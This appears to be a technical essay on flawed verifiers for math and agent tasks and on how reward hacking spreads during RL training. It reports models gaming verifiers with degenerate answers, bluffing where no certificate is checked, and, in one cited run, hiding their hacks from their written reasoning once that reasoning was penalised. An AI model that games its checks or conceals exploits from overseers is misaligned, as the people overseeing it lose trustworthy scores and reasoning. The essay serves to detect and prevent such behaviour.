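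The setter should run these tests with the same settings the grader will have in use. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) does this for graders that later supply the reward in training. Each grader receives only the last boxed expression in a reply or, if there is no box, the last 1,000 characters. The contentless replies contain no box, so they reach the grader unchanged both in the test and in training. If the setter tested a grader on complete replies but used it on extracted answers, the acceptance rates could be quite different.

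### Two accepted answers to a question that has one

If a question has exactly one answer and the verifier accepts two different ones, the written condition must be wrong. Lin and colleagues use this principle to find unfaithful Lean statements, so they give their prover a higher reward when two values pass.

In the mistranslated candy problem, the correct answer is 3, but the Lean statement accepts any divisor of 12. With 3 filled in, the statement and a proof could look like this:

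```lean
theorem candies : ∃ k : ℕ, 12 = 3 * k := by
  first | exact ⟨4, rfl⟩ | exact ⟨2, rfl⟩
```

The proof tries k = 4 and, if that fails, k = 2. Lean accepts the proof because 12 = 3 × 4. The same proof still works with 6 in place of 3 in the statement, because 12 = 6 × 2. The original question can't have both 3 and 6 as its answer, so the statement is unfaithful. Two separate proofs would show this equally well.

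To measure how often this happens, Lin and colleagues took 626 mathematics problems with unique answers and had three openly available models translate them into Lean. They replaced the answer in each statement with a blank and supplied eight candidates, one correct and seven wrong. Two provers made ten attempts at each statement. Lean accepted at least one candidate for 46% of the statements and two different candidates for 5.4%.

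The test and some further runs flagged 225 statements, or 6.1% of the total. Lin and colleagues asked two language models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, to compare each flagged statement with the original problem. Both models classified 187 as unfaithful and 17 as faithful, and they disagreed on the other 21. When Lin and colleagues told the models that Lean had accepted two values for each of the 17, both models reclassified all 17 as unfaithful.

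That reversal is weak evidence, because the follow-up question strongly hinted at the right reply. The pairs of Lean proofs are much better evidence, because no faithful statement could accept both values if the problem has one answer and the two values really differ. The 17 cases therefore show that comparing a statement with its source can miss errors that a proof reveals.

Better translators make fewer of these errors. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements, the test flagged only 11 of the 626 problems (1.8%).

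The test can't show that a statement is faithful because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, a wrong statement may also accept only one value. If a model translated "What is 12 ÷ 4?" as "12 ÷ 3 = answer", Lean would accept only 4. A statement that asks for the complete set of solutions to a condition also accepts only one answer, even if the condition is wrong, because only one set contains exactly the objects that meet it.

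The test also depends on the provers, which may fail to prove the statement for a second value. On AIME problems from 2025, Lean accepted at least one value for 20.3% of the statements and two values for 12.2%, so the test flagged more than half of the statements that the provers could prove for at least one value. They proved nothing for the other 79.7%, and it would be unwise to assume that those statements are less often flawed.

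The test does not work for questions with several correct answers. It also does not work for restated answers, because a correct restatement has the same value as the intended answer.

A setter who knows the correct answer can run a simpler version of the test by asking a prover to prove the statement with a wrong answer filled in. If the question has only one answer, a single such proof shows that the statement is unfaithful.

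### Reading accepted answers

Some defects can be found only by a person reading the statements or the answers. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of a fixed set of 100 Lean statements, mostly solved research problems and small tests of definitions. The auditors combined manual and language-model checks with corrections contributors had already made. They found 14 unfaithful statements and regard this as a lower bound.

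Of the 14, seven differed slightly from the original but were at least as hard to prove, and four were impossible to prove. The other three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those allowed a trivial shortcut. Degenerate proofs could therefore add at most two percentage points to a system's score, and the four impossible statements cap it at 96%.

AI provers can help people decide which statements to read. The collection's maintainers regularly run AlphaProof on the whole collection to try to prove and disprove each statement. When they inspect the results by hand, they mostly find errors in the statements. Contributors have corrected 291 such errors, including those found in other ways.

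An unexpectedly easy proof is a good reason to read the statement again. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives the example of a problem by Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online catalogue. An AI prover called Aristotle solved a version that was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

Programs can find some defects without a prover. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes checkers that search for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions, stray axioms and common traps in Lean's arithmetic, where 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and dividing by 0 gives 0. The researchers ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, 10,318 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked proof of a defect.

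These counts are not error rates, because several of the 13 versions contain the same problems and many of the warnings are harmless. Of the 398 proven defects, 199 are axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a solver can cite the desired result if it is among them.

Contradictory assumptions are just as damaging. An early version of one CombiBench problem concerned the smallest period of a sequence and assumed that no number smaller than N was a period. But the Lean definition counted 0 as a period of every sequence, so the assumption could never hold, and a solver could prove the theorem without doing any of the combinatorics.

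Defects can also lower scores. The researchers corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved 3 of the corrected versions and the other solved 2. By contrast, provers scored lower on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, after other researchers repaired statements that were too weak. These effects can partly cancel each other out, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are sound.

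Language models can narrow down what a person has to read, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

When an AI model also writes the verifiers, the setter has even more reason to read the answers they accept. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) removed one assumption from each of a set of true theorems to produce false ones. For instance, "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2". The task is to supply a counterexample, here the number 2. For each false claim, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate Python program that checks that the counterexample meets the remaining assumptions and violates the conclusion.

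The researchers reviewed the verdicts of these programs rather than their code, because reading thousands of programs line by line would have been slow. One author, who had graduate training in the relevant areas, judged 177 witnesses that models had produced for held-out problems.

| Verifier's verdict | Witnesses | Verdict confirmed | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 101 | 99 | 2 |
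| Rejected | 76 | 74 | 2 |

One of the wrongly accepted witnesses met the assumptions but didn't violate the conclusion, and the other contained a malformed algebraic structure. Zouak and colleagues found no evidence of reward hacking and traced none of the errors to a faulty verifier. That last finding is hard to reconcile with the first witness, because a verifier is supposed to check that the conclusion is violated.

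Both wrong rejections had causes outside the verifier's code. In one case, the solver's instructions used a name for matrices that the verifier didn't recognise. In the other, the theorem was still true after the researchers removed the assumption, and the model correctly replied that there was no counterexample. An audit of only accepted witnesses would have missed both problems.

### How many answers to read

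Suppose a setter reads n accepted answers and finds no degenerate ones. If a share p of all accepted answers is degenerate, the chance of drawing n good ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After reading 30 good answers, the setter can only say that the degenerate share is probably below 10%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 good answers, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

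Zouak and colleagues audited 101 accepted witnesses and identified none as reward hacking, so the upper bound on the rate of reward hacking is 3/101, or about 3%. This treats the two invalid witnesses they found as ordinary errors. Counting both gives an upper bound of about 6% on the share of accepted witnesses that are invalid for any reason.

Both bounds assume that the witnesses are independent random draws from all the accepted witnesses the setter cares about. The formula would not apply if the setter had picked out suspiciously short answers to read. Zouak and colleagues spread their sample over six areas of mathematics, four training runs and three training methods, but they don't say how they chose individual witnesses. Some witnesses may be answers to the same problem from different training runs, and these would not be independent.

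The sample also mixes models with different incentives. Of the 177 witnesses, 31 came from models trained only to imitate examples, with no reward from the verifier. A bound for the rewarded models alone would be based on fewer accepted witnesses, so it would probably be higher than 3%.

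## Rewarding accepted answers in training and in open-ended agent work

If a verifier accepts degenerate answers on 5% of a benchmark's tasks, it inflates a model's score by at most five percentage points. The same flaw can do much more damage in training, because each reward makes similar answers more likely. In Tan's experiment, for example, it led to Dafny programs that returned 0 for every input.

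### Two answers with the same reward

Suppose a model can give one of three answers to a question: a genuine answer, a degenerate answer that the verifier also accepts, or a wrong answer that it rejects. Each answer i has a score θ(i), and the model gives it with probability

π(i) = exp(θ(i)) / (the sum of exp(θ(j)) over all answers j)

This rule for turning scores into probabilities is a softmax policy. The reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, so the average reward equals p, the total probability of the accepted answers.

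Plain policy gradient, the simplest training method, changes each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward. Raising θ(a) a little makes answer a more likely and takes probability from all the others. If the verifier accepts a, only the probability taken from rejected answers increases p, and the effect works out as π(a)(1 − p). The same is true of another accepted answer b, so the gap between their scores changes at the rate

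d(θ(a) − θ(b))/dt = (π(a) − π(b))(1 − p)

The likelier answer therefore pulls ahead, whichever it is. The model tries it more often, so training reinforces it more often.

Natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the answers' probabilities rather than their scores. It raises the scores of all accepted answers at the same rate, so the ratios between their probabilities stay fixed.

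Suppose the model starts with a 2% chance of the genuine answer and a 30% chance of the degenerate one. The two methods then give these results:

| Total acceptance | Genuine, plain gradient | Degenerate, plain gradient | Genuine, natural gradient | Degenerate, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (start) | 2% | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| 55% | 2.2% | 52.8% | 3.4% | 51.6% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 88.6% | 5.6% | 84.4% |
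| 99% | 0.5% | 98.5% | 6.2% | 92.8% |

With natural gradient, training ends with a probability of about 6% for the genuine answer and 94% for the degenerate one. With plain policy gradient, the genuine answer's probability rises slightly at first, because probability shifts from the wrong answer to both accepted ones, and then starts falling toward zero. Both runs would look successful to someone watching only the reward.

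This illustration is simplified. A real model can write the same answer in many ways, and its answers share parameters, so training on one question changes its behaviour on others. But the illustration suggests that the outcome depends on how common degenerate answers are relative to genuine ones. If the model finds a loophole in 0.1% of its attempts and a genuine answer in 2%, training with natural gradient ends with about 5% degenerate answers. On a problem so hard that only 0.01% of attempts are genuine, the same loophole accounts for 91% of the final answers.

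### When correctness falls as reward rises

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses the general case, in which answers share parameters. It defines a hack as an accepted response that fails the intended task. It tracks two quantities during training, the acceptance probability p and the hacked share q (the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks). Correctness, the probability of a correct response, is then p(1 − q).

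Correctness falls while reward rises whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. For example, if p rises from 50% to 52% while q rises from 30% to 34%, correctness falls from 35% to 34.3% even though the reward goes up.

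Two effects determine whether q grows. The first, which the paper calls hack bias, arises because hacks contribute to the reward in proportion to their share, so training moves the model towards them. This effect either favours hacks or is zero. The second is leakage from correct responses to hacks. Parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones may also favour hacks over correct responses, for instance if both begin the same way. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it disfavours hacks.

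In the three-answer illustration, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, in the paper's units. Their sum is positive only if q is above one half, so the likelier accepted answer wins. With shared parameters, hacks can win from a smaller share. The researchers tested this on contextual bandits, simple learning problems in which each attempt is a single choice followed by a reward. When hacks made up 10% of the accepted responses at the start, correctness improved. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

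They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so copying the hint produced a wrong answer that passed. For example, if the correct output were 47193, a hint of 20693 would pass.

Before the reward training, the model learned from a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of training with the verifier's verdicts as the reward, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows how far the process can go but not what is typical, because the researchers built the task to have an easy exploit.

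The training record alone can't reveal the problem. Two setters could use the same model, questions and verifier but disagree about whether {x | x² = 4} is a degenerate answer. Their training runs would produce identical records of questions, answers and verdicts, so no program could determine from the record alone which setter it came from. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a general version of this, and also proves that no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without reducing correct responses. The setter has to supply the missing information, and can supply some of it with a permitted vocabulary that excludes `sInf`.

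The paper's remedy is to audit some accepted responses to find out whether they are actually correct. At each step, the trainer calculates a parameter change that would make the audited hacks less likely, removes the part that would affect the growth of total acceptance, and adds the rest to the normal update. Acceptance grows as before, so any probability that the hacks lose goes to correct responses. In one of the bandit experiments, skipping the removal step initially reduced correct responses along with the hacks.

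On the digit task, this correction raised correctness to 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted response and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The second figure is encouraging because the mathematical guarantee assumes that the audits cover every hack the model produces. But in a run with a million accepted answers, auditing a quarter would mean 250,000 audits, so in practice the auditor would have to be a slower and stricter program, with people checking a small sample of its work.

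Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A setter could use these measurements to find out why a degenerate answer is spreading before deciding what to change.

### What it costs to close the loophole

If the setter fixes the verifier so that it rewards only the genuine answer, the model from the illustration succeeds in 2% of its attempts instead of 32%.

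A low success rate can bring training almost to a halt. GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt scores 0, there is nothing to reinforce. With eight attempts and a 2% success rate, the chance of this is 0.98⁸, or 85%. Before the fix, when the success rate was 32%, it was 0.68⁸, or about 5%. At the 2% rate, the model would need 149 attempts at each problem to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

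Closing the loophole late is even worse. By the time acceptance reached 99% under plain policy gradient, the probability of the genuine answer had fallen to about 0.5%. If the loophole were closed then, a group of eight answers would contain no success 96% of the time. A setter who discovers a loophole midway through a run should therefore consider returning to an earlier version of the model.

The simplest way to get more successes is to start with easier problems. At a 25% success rate, only 10% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. A curriculum that moves from easy problems to hard ones doesn't change the reward, so it doesn't open a new loophole in it. However, easy problems may have loopholes of their own. A table or an exhaustive search is often enough to solve a small case, and the model may come to rely on it.

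The candidate lists that Lin and colleagues give their prover also make answers easier to find. During training, they build each list by altering a known answer and usually include the correct one, so the prover has to recognise and prove the answer but rarely has to discover it. In one test on 630 problems, a small model supplied the candidates and a 1.7-billion-parameter prover had up to eight attempts. The prover considered all the candidates in each attempt and proved the correct answer for 40.5% of the problems. The model it was based on, which took the candidates one at a time, did so for 34.6%. Candidate lists suit training a model to prove answers but are less useful for training it to find them, and building the lists for training requires problems with known answers.

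Partial credit is riskier. Lin and colleagues' reward includes 0.1 for a correctly formatted response whose proof fails, and Tan's paid the same for a program that only compiled. Such payments encourage a model to produce valid code before it can solve anything. But consider a genuine attempt that succeeds 2% of the time, compiles without passing 48% of the time and otherwise fails to compile. Its average reward is

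0.02 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.068

The setter's fix for one loophole created another. An empty program always compiles, so it earns 0.1 and training favours it.

Making the partial credit smaller helps less than one might expect, because standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group where some attempts earn 0.1 and the rest earn 0, that difference counts as much as one between 1 and 0. At a 2% success rate, most groups contain no success, so partial credit would provide most of the training signal.

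### Paying for a claim or for a certificate

The empty program is the better choice because a small, certain reward is worth more than a larger, uncertain one. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) work out when this happens for a model that can either make an unverifiable claim or offer evidence that a program can check.

In the paper's main example, the model has to say whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. This is a certificate, because a program can run the function on that input and confirm the failure. The model can also answer "correct", which no number of tests can confirm. A grader that relies on tests has to reward "correct" whenever the tests find no failure, so it also rewards that answer for functions whose bugs the tests miss.

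Let b be the payment for the claim, r the payment for an accepted certificate, and p the share of the model's certificates that the checker accepts. (This p is different from total acceptance.) On a buggy program, the bluff earns b and an attempt at a counterexample earns pr on average. The attempt wins if

pr/b > 1

One of Bottman and Oblomkov's models, which has 3 billion parameters, started training with p = 0.735. If the two rewards are equal, pr/b is also 0.735 and training favors bluffing. It stops favoring bluffing only when the reward for a counterexample is at least 1.36 times the reward for the claim.

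They tested this threshold in seven conditions. Besides two code models, they used Datalog, a simple logical language. The model receives facts and rules and has to say whether a statement follows from them. It can show that the statement follows by giving a proof, or that it doesn't by listing everything that does. They deliberately set a reward of b for saying "it follows" without a valid proof, so that this claim could stand in for "correct". The remaining condition used primary-school arithmetic, where saying "I don't know" earned a guaranteed reward and answering was the risky option.

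Honesty here means how often the model gives the verdict that requires evidence when that verdict is right. In arithmetic, it means the share of problems the model answers. A run survived if its final honesty was at least 60% and collapsed if it was at most 20%.

| Starting model and task | p | Highest pr/b at which every run collapsed | Lowest pr/b at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
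| Datalog, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after training on certificates only | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after training on certificates only | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Arithmetic with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

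No run above 1 collapsed. The threshold for code is only roughly known because the gaps there are wide, and many entries come from a single run.

Honesty survived in some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 because p rises when a checker rewards only valid certificates. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which the model has to get better at finding certificates before bluffing displaces them. At pr/b = 0.95 on the easier Datalog task, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. For comparison, they used a "lottery" that rewarded certificates at random, valid or not, with the same average reward as at the start. Honesty collapsed in every lottery run below the threshold. The check therefore matters even when it doesn't change the initial average reward, because it rewards the model for getting better at finding valid certificates.

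Making the reward for certificates much larger causes the opposite error. Training that makes the model say "buggy" about buggy programs also makes it say "buggy" about correct ones. At pr/b = 2, the two code models called correct programs correct about as often after training as before it. At pr/b = 3, the share of correct programs they called correct fell from 80% and 74% to 45% and 52%. Training on correct programs likewise makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy ones, so runs just above the threshold become less honest before they recover. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed correct programs from one run, this early drop in honesty disappeared, but within 30 steps the model was calling every correct program buggy.

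They suggest starting with a large reward for certificates, then reducing it once the model's p has risen enough to keep pr/b above 1. On the harder Datalog task, a model first trained on certificates alone stayed at least 67% honest at a reward ratio that reduced an untrained model's honesty to between 4% and 15%. All of these models are small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and it is not yet known whether the same numbers hold for larger ones.

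If both verdicts have certificates, the setter can avoid the problem by giving no reward for unsupported claims. The Datalog models trained this way stayed at least 90% honest throughout. The setter can do the same for a yes/no question in Lean, since the solver can prove either the proposition or its negation. This only partly works for a "find" question, because a solver can present an object to show that a solution exists, but usually has no certificate after searching and finding nothing.

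### Paying for "no answer found"

A setter may want to reward an honest "no answer found" so that a stuck solver has an alternative to a degenerate answer. But the reward must be small. If a genuine answer scores 1 and the solver finds one 2% of the time, any reward above 0.02 makes giving up score better on average than trying, and "no answer found" becomes a vacuous answer that works for every question.

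Many abstention schemes instead pay 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile if p − λ(1 − p) is positive, where p is now the chance that an answer is correct, so the largest useful penalty is

λ = p/(1 − p)

The arithmetic model in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment initially answered correctly 70.1% of the time, which gives a limit of about 2.3. It ended up saying "I don't know" to nearly everything with a penalty of about 9, but kept answering with a penalty of about 3, presumably because its accuracy improved quickly enough. At a 2% success rate, the limit would be 0.02, too small to discourage much guessing.

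The right reward for a safe fallback depends on the problem and on the model's current ability, so a fixed reward will be wrong for most of the training run. Bottman and Oblomkov mention a system by Arora and colleagues that keeps this reward at a fixed multiple of the model's running success rate. They also cite Song and colleagues, who mixed unanswerable questions into the training problems and rewarded refusal only on those. The second method seems well suited to construction tasks, because a setter can often create impossible ones, such as finding a whole-number solution to an equation that has none. A model that says "no answer found" to everything then gets no reward on the solvable problems. The setter has to make the impossible tasks look like the others, or the model can learn to recognise them by their wording.

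### Penalising the reasoning instead of the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes shows that the model is about to exploit a verifier. A setter might want to penalise such passages. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts reached the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

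During the run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model's remarks about hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to mention its hacks less often.

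Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. The penalty would then have hidden far more hacks than it prevented, because the number the model mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46.

A rule about the form of the answer has this drawback to a lesser extent. If the grader rejects `sInf`, the model can't earn the reward by submitting `sInf` and leaving that out of its reasoning. It may find another expression that the rule doesn't cover, but a reader is more likely to notice if the reasoning is still honest. The setter should therefore penalize only the answer and use the reasoning only to decide which answers to read.

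### Reports, papers and agent work

AI agents also produce reports, research papers and plans, for which nobody can write a complete condition. A common substitute is a rubric, or list of criteria. A grader, usually a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the share met becomes the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cites two 2026 papers on reward hacking in this kind of training.

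Suppose a town asks an agent whether to replace its street lights with LED lamps. The rubric requires the report to state the current energy cost, estimate the savings, cite three sources, discuss a risk and make a recommendation. A report can do all this with an invented estimate, three sources that have little to do with street lights and a warning that costs may be higher than expected. Like a program that returns 0, this vacuous answer passes because each criterion tests whether something is present but not whether it is any good.

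The setter could improve the rubric by rewarding certificates instead of claims. The criterion "The report estimates the savings" rewards a claim. The setter could instead require a spreadsheet that starts from the town's electricity bills and that a program can recalculate. Each citation could also include a quoted sentence, which a program would check for in the source. If only 60% of the agent's quotations pass this check, the reward for a verified quotation must be at least 1.67 times the reward for an unverified citation to make quoting worthwhile. It is simpler to give unverified citations no reward.

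Certificates can be degenerate too. An agent that earns a reward for each verified quotation can quote dozens of true but irrelevant sentences. The setter can limit this by naming the claims that need support, such as the price of the lamps and how long they last, and rewarding the agent only once for each. A person still has to judge whether the quoted sentence supports the claim and whether the recommendation follows from the evidence.

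Even the best automated checking can't fully judge a mathematical paper. If an AI system submits a paper with a complete Lean proof, the kernel determines whether the formal theorem follows from the axioms. A reader still has to decide whether the theorem matches the paper's title and introduction, whether the definitions are the usual ones, and whether the result is new and important.

When an agent does practical work, the task setter can often check the state of the world afterwards instead of using a rubric. For example, an agent asked to arrange a meeting for three people succeeds if the invitation is in all three calendars at a time when everyone is free, even if its written summary is poor. This kind of check is harder to pass with empty text, but it has the same problems as any other verifier.

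### Form rules and human reading

A practical policy for training is to combine rules about the form of an answer with regular human reading of a random sample. The rules can be applied to millions of attempts and remove the degenerate answers that the setter can predict, while the readers look for any others.

Readers have to keep checking accepted answers throughout the run, because the share that are degenerate changes. In Helff and colleagues' experiment, the reward for tabulated answers began to grow only at about step 250, so an audit at step 100 would have given false reassurance. When 6% of accepted answers are degenerate, a sample of 50 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Readers who take such a sample every 50 steps should usually notice a new exploit well before it accounts for most accepted answers.

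The main objection to form rules is that they also penalize good answers that the setter didn't expect. Rejecting −W(1) as the root of x + eˣ = 0 loses the model one point in a benchmark, but in training it teaches the model to avoid the Lambert function, possibly on other problems too. And if every correct answer needs a forbidden function, only answers that exploit a gap in the rules can still be rewarded.

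An appendix to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* partly supports this objection. It shows that total correctness can fall even as hacks become rarer if the verifier rejects some correct responses, because those responses may disappear faster than the accepted correct ones increase. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts are good answers in a permitted form and 3% are good answers in a forbidden one. If training eliminates the 3% before the 2% has grown to 5%, the model gets worse for a while. It may also permanently lose some variety in its answers, which matters most on open problems, where the form of the answer is hard to predict.

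This is a good reason to use form rules carefully, but they are still worth using. Without one, a model that starts with 30% degenerate answers and 2% genuine ones is likely to lose most of its genuine answers anyway, including the unusual ones. The setter can reduce the damage by adding a third verdict for answers that Lean accepts but that use a constant not on the permitted list. The trainer can leave these attempts out of the group instead of giving them a reward of 0, so that training doesn't push the model towards the unusual form or directly away from it. People can then read a sample of the excluded answers. If 3% of a million attempts are excluded, that is 30,000 answers, and one in a hundred of those is 300. A reader who finds −W(1) among them can add W to the list, and later attempts that use it will earn the reward.
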